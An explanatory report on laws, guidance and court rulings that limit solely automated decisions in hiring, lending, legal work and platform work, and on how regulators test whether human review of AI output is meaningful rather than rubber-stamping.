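# Bans on AI deciding alone in hiring, finance, legal work and security: where the line falls and how compliance is tested

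## What the bans forbid, and the points at which a machine can take over a decision

Some laws, supplier contracts and company policies forbid AI systems from making significant decisions about people on their own. Significant decisions are those with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, such as refusing a loan, a job or bail. An AI system may still give a score, rank, label, draft or proposed action to a person who is meant to decide, and any such output is a recommendation. The rules forbid decisions that no person really made, but it is hard to tell when that has happened.

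College Recruiter's *UK regulator calls bullshit on claim by employers that they review applications* (2026), a post on a job board's blog, describes a hypothetical but familiar case. An employer receives 1,000 applications, and software scores them and shortlists the top 50. A recruiter reviews those 50, picks ten to interview and forwards three finalists to the hiring manager, who makes one offer. A person took part in every choice that led to the offer, but the other 950 applicants were rejected based on the software's scores, and nobody at the company read their applications.

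A recruiter who merely approves a machine's list has not made the decision, according to the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's March 2026 report on recruitment, describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a score of red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but reads only the greens and some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping (approving recommendations without examining the case) and classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions, which are significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The green candidates in the same round did get meaningful human involvement, which is review before the decision takes effect, by someone with the competence, information and authority to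 change it.

Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed that their tools only supported decisions, but many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*. Just over 30 employers took part, all volunteers, and the ICO says it did not conduct an audit. The finding shows that the pattern exists, but not how common it is among employers generally.

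### From data to appeal

An application goes through roughly eight steps before its final outcome: data, score, threshold, filtering or ranking, recommendation, review, action and appeal. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that in the early steps, the system searches an application for certain words, skills or qualifications, scores or ranks it, and may reject it below a set threshold before a recruiter can look at it. The system can take over the decision at any of the eight steps, sometimes without anyone having chosen to let it.

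Software can take over part of a hiring decision when it gathers the data or calculates the score. A recruiter who sees only what the software extracted from a CV cannot weigh what it left out. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), rejects human work on entering data, building the model or choosing its weights (such as more for adaptability and less for experience) as a substitute for review, although employers sometimes point to it. Design happens long before any decision about a real applicant, so it cannot alter a specific outcome.

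A cut-off fixed in advance is harder to classify. According to the ICO, a system makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a simple human rule, such as accepting only the payment cards a business has chosen to take. A lettings platform that weighs a person's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour before it allows a lease does make a decision, because the outcome depends on an evaluation of that person. A pass mark of 70 on a suitability score seems to belong with the lettings platform, because the human chose only the number, and who falls below it depends on the machine's evaluation of each applicant. An employer may well defend the pass mark as a simple rule like the payment-card one. A requirement to hold a driving licence would be such a rule, because the machine would not have to evaluate the applicant.

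The next point is the upstream filter, an automated step that removes or ranks cases before they reach a reviewer, the person assigned to examine a recommendation before it takes effect. Ranking can have the same effect as removal. For example, a recruiter with ten interview slots and one morning never reaches application number 600, even though nobody deleted it. Later review, however careful, does not help cases that never reach the reviewer. The ICO's *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes* reports that the conflict between saving labour and reviewing each candidate at each stage was most noticeable in rejections.

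Cases that do reach a reviewer may come with a decision already filled in. If the screen opens with "reject" ticked, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes a reason, a form and perhaps a conversation with a manager. This gives even a reviewer with full authority to disagree an incentive to agree. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it, also makes agreement more likely.

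A deadline can also remove the need for a click. If the recommendation takes effect at five o'clock unless someone objects, an absent reviewer and an approving one produce the same result. AI agents, which carry out actions themselves, such as sending the rejection or locking an account, can act on a recommendation with no step in between. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates what it terms prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, all of which an agent can run through in one go. The usual remedy is an approval step, where the software stops until a person authorises the action. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects an agent's degree of autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice, and that it cites human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging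 control.

Human intervention, in the legal sense, is a person's review of an automated decision after it has been made, at the request of the person affected. The review can correct a wrong result, but a machine still made the original decision. It also helps only people who know about the decision and contest it, so the automated decision stands for everyone else.

### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

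Companies and policymakers usually describe the reviewer's role by its position relative to a "loop". A person "in the loop" must act before the decision goes ahead. A person "on the loop" watches the system run and can step in. "Over the loop" is a looser term, mostly used for someone who sets the system's limits and looks at its overall results without following individual cases.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to early work on remotely operated machines, where sensor, controller and actuator form a real circuit that engineers can extend to include a human operator. A system that scores applicants has no such circuit; it takes in information from many places and produces a decision. They object that the phrase suggests safety without specifying what the person sees, when the person can intervene, or whether intervening has any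 effect.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" but define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default but the person can prevent, modify or override it. They compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. An older ten-level scale of automation places a computer that acts if the human approves one level of machine authority below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux consider the move from the first arrangement to the second a change in kind, and the five o'clock deadline makes that change.

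Which decisions a person can correct also depends on when they step in. Someone who watches in real time can change a decision as it is made, and someone who checks a batch before its release can change any decision in it. Someone who audits decisions weekly, after they take effect, can change only later ones. A person who sets limits in advance shapes the range of possible decisions but does not change individual ones. Baum and Laux call this the anticipatory mode, and it comes closest to "over the loop".

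The classification also depends on which decision is being considered. In the opening case, the recruiter is a necessary link for the ten interview invitations, because nobody gets one without the recruiter. For the 950 rejections, the recruiter is at most a corrector, and only if the software lets the recruiter view those applicants' files. An employer who says its hiring has a human in the loop may be describing only the invitations.

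A person can hold either position without exercising any judgement. Baum and Laux stress that someone whose click is compulsory is a necessary link, however routine the clicking has become. A corrector who never intervenes may be following every case and agreeing, or may not be watching at all, and the decisions are the same either way. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human overseer" for someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the process and intervene to reduce risk substantially. On their view, a well-prepared corrector may protect people better than someone who must approve every decision but does so perfunctorily. Regulators have begun to take a similar view. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, a law firm's summary, notes the ICO's position that some human involvement does not necessarily take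 a decision outside the rules on solely automated ones.

Outside hiring the same problem turns up at different steps:

- **Lending.** In an ICO example, a retail bank's profiling system raises or withholds a customer's credit limit in real time, and no human looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result. The person enters only at appeal. (The EU's highest court has gone further back along the chain and held that producing a credit score can itself be a decision.)
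- **Courts.** A judge receives a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Baum and Laux class the judge as a necessary link who weighs the score alongside independent legal reasoning. That is how the arrangement should work. Whether a particular judge reasons independently once the number is on the page is a matter for evidence.
- **Security.** A bank's software freezes an account on suspicion of fraud, which the ICO says can be a significant decision. The bank has a good reason to act first, because by the time an analyst approves the freeze the money may have gone. An analyst who reviews it afterwards can lift the freeze, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment.

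### Law, contract and company policy

The EU's ban is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. The quoted wording is from the UK's former version, as reproduced in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records a penalty under that article and under a separate duty to inform people. Uber has appealed. Its process automatically suspended drivers for low customer ratings or suspected fraud, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated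 Decision Making* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that the deactivations ran from 2018 to 2022 with no human review. On those facts the case is easy, because there was no reviewer whose work had to be assessed, so it offers little guidance for an employer whose process ends with a recruiter's review.

The UK had the same ban until 5 February 2026, when new provisions replaced it. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British employer may now automate its rejections in many cases if it tells applicants, lets them contest the result and offers human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive categories of data. Whether the employer owes those safeguards still depends on whether a person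 or a machine made the decision.

A developer's terms of use may also forbid a deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support its decisions, from automating decisions of this kind, but those terms are a contract between two businesses. A company's own policy binds its staff, but the company can rewrite it. Some statements that resemble such a policy describe current practice and promise even less. Ayrshire College's *Rights relating to automated decision making and profiling*, for example, says that the college makes no solely automated decisions "at this time" and will update its privacy notices if that changes.

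### Why forbid it, and why not

Supporters of these rules usually start with the risk of error. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that a fault such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people. Systems that learn from past decisions may repeat or amplify past discrimination. Profiling also judges people by the groups their data place them in, and what is true of most of a group may be false of a particular applicant. People often cannot see how a decision about them was made, which makes it hard to challenge.

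Dignity and accountability would remain reasons for the bans even if machines made few mistakes. Wilson and colleagues take both from the debate about lethal weapons and see them in health care and finance too. The dignity argument is that someone who loses a job or their liberty deserves a decision from a person who can understand their circumstances, even if a machine would have reached the same one. Accountability requires someone who will answer for the outcome, and a badly written rule can weaken it. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that requirements for human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame for the harm.

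The main objection to the bans is that people may make worse decisions than machines. The ICO grants that automation can be faster and more consistent than human decision-makers. Wilson and colleagues also point to a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of human and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. When the AI was stronger than the human, the combination did worse than the AI alone. If that carries over to hiring and lending, adding a human reviewer to a good model could reduce accuracy.

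This objection is serious but limited. A person working with an AI can do worse than the better of the two would alone, yet still do better than the person would alone. Dignity and accountability are also arguments for human review, and a society might reasonably accept some extra mistakes for their sake. But those arguments hold only if the reviewer actually decides. A reviewer who simply approves the machine's output adds cost and delay without benefiting the applicant.

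Baum and Laux's test is whether a decision would still come out if the person were removed. The manager who clicks to reject the candidates marked red passes, because no rejection goes out without the click. A test better suited to the bans is whether the outcome would change if the recommendation were different but the person and the file stayed the same. Had the software marked one of those candidates green, the manager would have read the answers, and the candidate might have had an interview. Some sensitivity to the recommendation is harmless, since a careful reviewer who gives a good score reasonable weight will sometimes decide differently in a close case. But if the outcome follows the recommendation even when the file plainly contradicts it, the software has made the decision. Nobody can rerun a single rejection with a different score, so the evidence has to come from many cases or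 from experiments that deliberately vary the score.

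## Laws that ask whether a person really reviewed the decision

Few laws require evidence of that kind. Most require that someone competent looked at the case in time and could have changed the result. A company can prepare for this test by training its staff and writing down their powers before it decides any cases. This makes the test practical, but it also lets a company have all the right paperwork while its reviewers read almost nothing.

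### Europe's rule against token review

Article 22(1) of the GDPR covers significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing but does not define the word. In guidelines they first drafted in 2017, European data-protection regulators rejected the literal reading, which would let a company escape the ban by having someone click "confirm". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper by the Dutch data-protection authority, quotes the central passages: a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

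In one example from the guidelines, an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, which does not count as human involvement. In another, the involvement counts because a person reviews the recommendation and considers other factors before making the final decision. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so it protects applicants even if they never learn that software was used.

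A lot of real reviewing falls between those examples. A loan officer might open every file, spend a few minutes on it, and still follow the score 98 times in 100. She has considered other factors, but they have almost never mattered. Perhaps the score is very good, or perhaps she stopped thinking about it months ago. The Dutch paper concedes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. (By "intervention" the authority means involvement in the decision itself, rather than an appeal afterwards.)

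Spain's regulator, the AEPD, has set a stricter standard. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* describes its formal warning to a company that planned to use AI to analyse CVs, score applications and rank them. The company called the software a support tool and said that a human would always make the final decision. The AEPD answered that this human must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion that the AI's output has not predetermined. That wording seems to rule out a reviewer who takes other factors into account, as the guidelines require, but still starts from the score and ends up at the same result. But a warning is preventive, and the AEPD can issue one without being certain that a company would break the law. The company had not yet introduced the tool, so the AEPD had no actual reviewer to judge.

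More practical answers may come in 2027. In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its next coordinated enforcement action. National regulators who volunteer will examine how employers use candidate-screening tools and whether that use complies with Article 22.

### The UK's draft criteria

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO explains "meaningful" with a non-exhaustive list of five criteria, and expects reviewers to apply them every time they make a decision about a person.

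The review must come before the decision takes effect, while the reviewer can still change it. Similarly, Hunton reports that the ICO considers it insufficient to look at the results afterwards when AI agents run advertising campaigns.

The ICO lists the ability to influence the outcome separately from the discretion and authority to alter the decision, but does not explain the difference. One sensible reading is that influence depends on the process and authority on the organisation, and that a reviewer needs both to really change a decision. On this reading, a benefits officer lacks influence if she has written permission to overrule a score but the software has no field for doing so. She lacks authority if the software has an override button but her manager has made it clear that nobody should press it.

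Reviewers should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, which is harder when the system is more complicated. The ICO notes that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to fully explain or challenge the outcome. It tells organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling when they judge whether the human involvement is meaningful. A half-day course may be enough for a system that adds up points for missed payments, but probably not for one that infers reliability from hundreds of behavioural signals. For some models, it isn't clear that any course would be enough.

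The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says the reviewer should take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based. Under the broader European guidelines, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees only what the software extracted from an application may satisfy the ICO's wording but miss what the software left out, so a cautious British employer would also show her the original application.

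The ICO also rejects ad hoc spot checks as a substitute for reviewing each case, because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. The test applies to each decision, not to the system as a whole. If an insurer checks one refusal in 20, nobody has reviewed the other 19.

A well-designed sample can still reveal a systematic fault, such as a model that misreads foreign qualifications, and correcting it helps everyone whose file nobody opened. An exhausted reviewer who approves all 20 refusals may never notice the fault. But sampling is quality control, and an organisation that relies on it can admit that its decisions are automated. This is now easier in the UK, where the law often permits such decisions with safeguards. An organisation under the EU's rules would need one of the exceptions to Article 22.

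In one of the draft's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a defined number of times, and the employer's HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as a decision with meaningful human involvement. In another example, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, and nobody reviews or adjusts the result. The ICO classes those pay decisions as solely automated.

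The lateness example is an easy case, so employers should be careful about applying it to other systems. The flag is a count of recorded events. An HR manager can understand it completely, check it against the shift rota, and know that a rail strike explains three of the five late arrivals. She would find it much harder to assess a flag that the same employee was "68% likely to become unreliable". The ICO also does not specify how long its HR manager spends on the data or whether she has ever declined to issue a warning, and most disputes would be about those details.

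All of this is still a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) expected the final version in the summer, while the ICO's own publication plan gave winter 2026. On 13 November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. (The regulator's name has changed in the meantime: the ICO (2026) announced that it would become the Information Commission on 30 September.)

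After the guidance, the regulator must write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations in force since 12 May 2026. Arnold & Porter do not expect the code to take effect before 2027. Courts would have to take it into account in relevant cases, as would the regulator in enforcement. The draft guidance has no such force, so an employer who thinks the five criteria go too far can argue today that Parliament required meaningful involvement and left the details open.

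### California: from helping to replacing

California's privacy regulations contain the most compact definition of human involvement. They apply to automated decisionmaking technology, which the California Privacy Protection Agency defines as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisionmaking, or substantially replace it. Technology substantially replaces human decisionmaking when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to exist, the reviewer must:

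1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A reviewer who fails any one of these does not count. The consequence is milder than in Europe because California allows the decision. A business that uses the technology for a significant decision must assess the risks, notify people beforehand, and let them opt out and obtain information, subject to exceptions. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to this technology.

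An earlier draft covered far more, including technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, meaning that a person used the output as a key factor. If a lender's loan officers read each file but relied mainly on the credit score, the lender would have had to notify applicants. Under the agency's final text, coverage depends instead on what the reviewer knew, did and was allowed to do, so the same lender owes no notice if its officers meet the three requirements.

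*FSOR Appendix B*, the part of the California Privacy Protection Agency's final statement of reasons that summarises and answers public comments, includes the objections to this change. Some critics argued that the new wording treats any process with minimal human involvement as risk-free. They said that human oversight had not prevented biased outcomes before, that reviewers often lack the specialist knowledge to question an algorithm, and that automation bias would grow as AI became normal at work. Others said employers had already relied on minimal human involvement to get around a New York City law on hiring algorithms. One proposed amendment would have required reviewers to have authority and enough time and resources, and to examine the developer's description of the system's logic.

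Among commenters who wanted lighter rules, several welcomed the narrower definition because it gave companies a workable threshold and brought California closer to other states, while others thought it still covered decades-old business tools, including hiring platforms and software that tracks safety metrics. Some objected to the duty to review "relevant" information, saying that relevance is subjective and that a reviewer could not go through everything that might be relevant. They preferred a test of whether the reviewer is equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, without a duty to review each one.

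That last proposal would have removed most of the protection, because it would have allowed what the critics feared, a reviewer who is equipped to analyse a result but never does. The agency rejected it, explaining that reviewers need not analyse "all" information but keeping the word "relevant". It also refused to exempt the search-term software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates, saying the rules would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. A keyword search used as an early filter could therefore fall under the rules.

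The California Privacy Protection Agency replied to the critics that the definition is a performance-based standard and that companies cannot certify themselves out of it. It declined to add a time and resources requirement to the text because the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. This reading helps anyone who wants to challenge hurried reviews, although it appears in the agency's explanation and not in the regulation.

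The critics still have the stronger argument on one point, because the business itself first judges whether its reviewers are good enough. If it wrongly concludes that they are, it sends no notice, and the people affected have no obvious reason to suspect that their refusal was automated. The agency can act against such a violation only after someone discovers it.

### The EU AI Act's requirements for an overseer

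Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a product-safety law for AI, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants, assess a person's creditworthiness, or help judges research or apply the law.

An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it malfunctions. The developer must enable her to interpret the output correctly and to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, decide not to use the system at all, or interrupt it, for example with a stop button. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

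Article 14 of the AI Act describes what an overseer must be able to do, so a developer can satisfy it even if no one ever overrules the system. It also does not forbid automated decisions. If a bank bought a compliant credit system and let it refuse applicants without human review, the obstacle would be Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act separately requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An overseer with 900 files a day could reasonably say that she lacks that support.

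The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as those used in hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Until then, anyone in the EU who wants to challenge a hiring or credit decision because no person really reviewed it has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

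### Dismissals that only a person may decide

The EU has gone further for app-based work such as ride-hailing and food delivery. Under Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Software may still flag a driver for low ratings or suspected fraud, but it may not remove drivers from the platform by itself, as Uber's software did in the Dutch case.

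The directive does not define what it means for a human to "take" a decision. A platform could employ someone to confirm suspensions all day, and a court would still have to decide whether the confirmations were a token gesture. But the directive has a useful provision that is missing from both the ICO's draft criteria and California's definition. It requires that the people who oversee automated systems have the competence, training and authority to override them. It also bars the platform from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising them for doing that job, which matters because people who expect to be punished for overriding a system are unlikely to do it.

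Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. An EU directive binds governments, so a driver generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Drivers in a country that misses the deadline will have to use the GDPR or existing national employment law.

### Judges, lawyers and arbitrators

By law, judges already make the decisions in court. They have full authority, are qualified, and act before the order takes effect, so a judge who signed whatever a chatbot produced would automatically meet most of the ICO's criteria. Rules for judges therefore focus on which parts of the work they may hand over to AI.

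*Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text but advises against it for legal research and analysis. The High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a stricter policy for the state's district courts in 2025. It bars judges from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments under any circumstances, and requires courts to record each use of an AI tool, including how a human verified the output. This record would be useful in a dispute, but it depends on judges reporting their own use.

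In California, a binding rule of court in force since September 2025 requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The rule covers court staff, but it covers judges only in work other than deciding cases. A separate standard covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases. That standard is only advisory, presumably out of respect for judicial independence, so the most consequential use of AI is subject to the weaker of the two.

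Similar rules apply to lawyers, whom clients hire for their judgement. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) says that lawyers may not rely on a generative AI tool alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that needs a lawyer's personal judgement. California's Senate Bill 574, in the version the state Senate passed in January 2026, would turn part of this into statute by requiring lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material and correct its errors. It would also bar court filings from containing any citation that the responsible lawyer had not personally read and verified.

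"Personally read" is an unusually concrete requirement because it concerns something the reviewer either did or didn't do, rather than her competence or authority. A made-up citation immediately shows that she didn't meet it, since nobody can have read a case that doesn't exist. There is no similar evidence when a recruiter never opens an application.

The Senate's version of the bill would also forbid arbitrators, the private judges chosen by the parties to a dispute, from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. This is directly relevant to a service that the American Arbitration Association launched in November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The software sets out each party's claims and lets the parties correct its account. It then assesses the merits and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes where necessary and signs.

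People could disagree about whether that arbitrator has delegated part of the decision. The association can argue that she is free to rewrite every line, and that a reasoned draft is far easier to check against the documents than a score alone. It can also point out that the parties chose the procedure. But whoever writes the first draft chooses which facts matter and the order in which to weigh them, and an arbitrator who corrects the draft has accepted those choices unless she starts again. A ban on delegating "any part" of the decision seems hard to reconcile with letting software propose the outcome. A law that required only meaningful review could allow the service if the arbitrator read the file.

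### Thirty seconds per file

Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing certain loans, and a reviewer has to approve each refusal before it goes out. Her contract gives her full authority to overrule the software, but she has 30 seconds to review each file.

The reviewer meets the ICO's timing criterion because no refusal takes effect without her, and she has authority on paper. Her ability to influence the outcome depends on how hard it is for her to disagree. If each override needs a written explanation that takes five minutes, time in which she could review ten other files, she will soon object only in the outrageous cases. She may also have adequate training, but knowing a model's weaknesses is of little use if she has no time to look for them.

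She is most likely to fail the requirement to consider the relevant data. Nobody can read three months of bank statements, a payslip and a letter explaining a missed payment in 30 seconds. But 30 seconds is enough for some files, such as an application from a 16-year-old to a lender that serves only adults. This is probably why neither the ICO nor California sets a minimum time, and why an average of 30 seconds does not prove that every review was inadequate. For any file that does need reading, however, her review should not count as meaningful human involvement under the UK draft or the European guidelines. In California she would fail the duty to analyse the output, if the courts accept the agency's view that analysing it includes taking the time needed to do so. She could hardly reach the independent conclusion that Spain's AEPD expects.

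The lender's files would still look respectable. An inspector who asked for proof of each criterion could expect something like this:

| Criterion | What a document can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A system log shows that each refusal went out after her approval | Very little, if the log is reliable |
| Influence | A test shows that the software accepts an override and sends the new result | Whether overriding costs her so much time that she avoids it |
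| Authority | A contract or policy allows her to overrule the software | Whether her manager discourages it |
| Training | Course records and test scores show what she knew on the day | Whether she applies it to the 400th file |
| Relevant data | A log shows which documents were available and which she opened | Whether she read them and gave them any weight |
| Independent conclusion | Written reasons show what she was prepared to put her name to | Whether she reached them herself or found them to fit the score |

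Records can disprove a review more easily than they can prove one. If the log shows that a reviewer never opened the bank statements, she did not consider them, even if the policy required her to. But a log showing that the statements were open on her screen for ten minutes doesn't prove that she read them, because she may have been away from her desk.

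## Laws and rulings that ask how much the machine's output counted

The test in a second group of laws is how much the software's output contributed to the result, so what the reviewer read matters less. If a low score leads to a refusal whichever reviewer is on duty, a log of opened documents does not help the lender. To set the limit on that influence, legislators have used "solely", "primarily", "substantially" and "materially", which mean different things and mostly come without a numerical threshold.

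### The credit score that was already a decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong.

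SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a commentary by Nathan Genicot. It described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. This argument was reasonable because SCHUFA lent no money and had no contract with OQ. The data-protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied to the score itself.

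In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so that it plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that scoring by the credit agency SCHUFA was automated profiling. The court found that the score had a significant effect because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was insufficient.

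The judges treated SCHUFA's calculation of the score as the decision, and did not examine what the bank's loan officer had read or whether she could have overruled the score. That calculation is just as automated however carefully a loan officer reviews the score afterwards. She could still affect the case indirectly by lending to enough people with low scores that the score no longer determined the outcome.

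The court also reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a "lacuna in legal protection". Someone subject to a solely automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under that reading, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA, and the bank generally could not provide it because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another refuse the applicant.

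The ruling does not outlaw credit scoring. An agency can rely on one of the exceptions to Article 22, such as a national law that authorises the decision and protects the people affected. Germany had a law on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was enough, because the law regulated how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them.

The German court found as a fact that a low score led to a refusal in "almost all cases", and the Court of Justice of the European Union did not turn that phrase into a percentage. A judge therefore has no threshold for assessing a local bank that refuses 80% of low-scoring applicants. A high score, however, did not necessarily secure a loan. A bank might reject low scorers automatically and examine everyone else carefully, in which case the score decides the matter only for the low scorers.

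Genicot welcomes the ruling but finds it hard to apply. The same score could be a decision at a bank that uses nothing else, but only one factor at a bank that weighs several. A credit agency must give people certain information before processing their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. He suggests that courts could treat every credit agency's score as a decision. He compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the later use. Under his proposal, nobody would have to measure a score's influence, but Article 22 would also restrict scores that had hardly affected anyone.

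The ruling probably extends to recruitment. A software company that scores applicants for an employer is in much the same position as SCHUFA if the employer rejects nearly everyone with a low score. The reasoning fits less well when an employer builds and runs its own scoring system, because the employer already has the information that an applicant would ask for. A court might then treat the employer's rejection as the decision and ask whether anyone reviewed it.

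In February 2025 the same court ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must see the information and weigh the agency's interests against the customer's. The ruling strengthened the right to an explanation but did not clarify what "draws strongly" means.

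### California's "solely" and "primarily"

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, distinguishes two levels of reliance on a machine's output. It applies when an employer disciplines or dismisses an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026).

An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system for either kind of decision. If the employer "primarily relies" on the output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If it relies on the output less than that, this law does not require the employer to corroborate the decision or to tell the employee about the system.

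The reviewer can corroborate the decision with the data behind the output or with other relevant information. Under the second option, the statute lists managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews. The word "or" lets an employer check the software's conclusion against only the data behind it.

Sometimes that is enough. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the bill for legislators, cites a company whose AI cameras wrongly penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the footage could see the other car. But if a warehouse system reported a worker idle for 40 minutes because her scanner had stopped transmitting, the scanner's records would match the report. The reviewer would learn about the fault only by asking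 the worker or her supervisor.

The committee was analysing the June 2026 draft, which required an independent investigation by a human reviewer. The final law requires less but, like the draft, it bars the employer from using the output for the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer can still dismiss the worker on other evidence.

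An employer that primarily relied on a system must give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer primarily relied on the system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact and mention the ban on retaliation. An employer that skipped the review would therefore have to put a false statement in writing. The employee can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of their data that the system used.

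All these duties depend on the phrase "primarily relies", which the statute does not define. National Law Review predicts litigation over it. Suppose a manager's dismissal formula gives 40% of the weight to a productivity score, 30% to the manager's own evaluation and 30% to peer reviews. The score is the largest factor but makes up less than half of the total. An employer would argue that "primarily" means more than half, and a dismissed employee would argue that it means more than any other factor. Either could be right, and many managers do not use percentages.

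Once someone has shown that an employer used a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. An employer that kept no record of its reasons could struggle to prove either.

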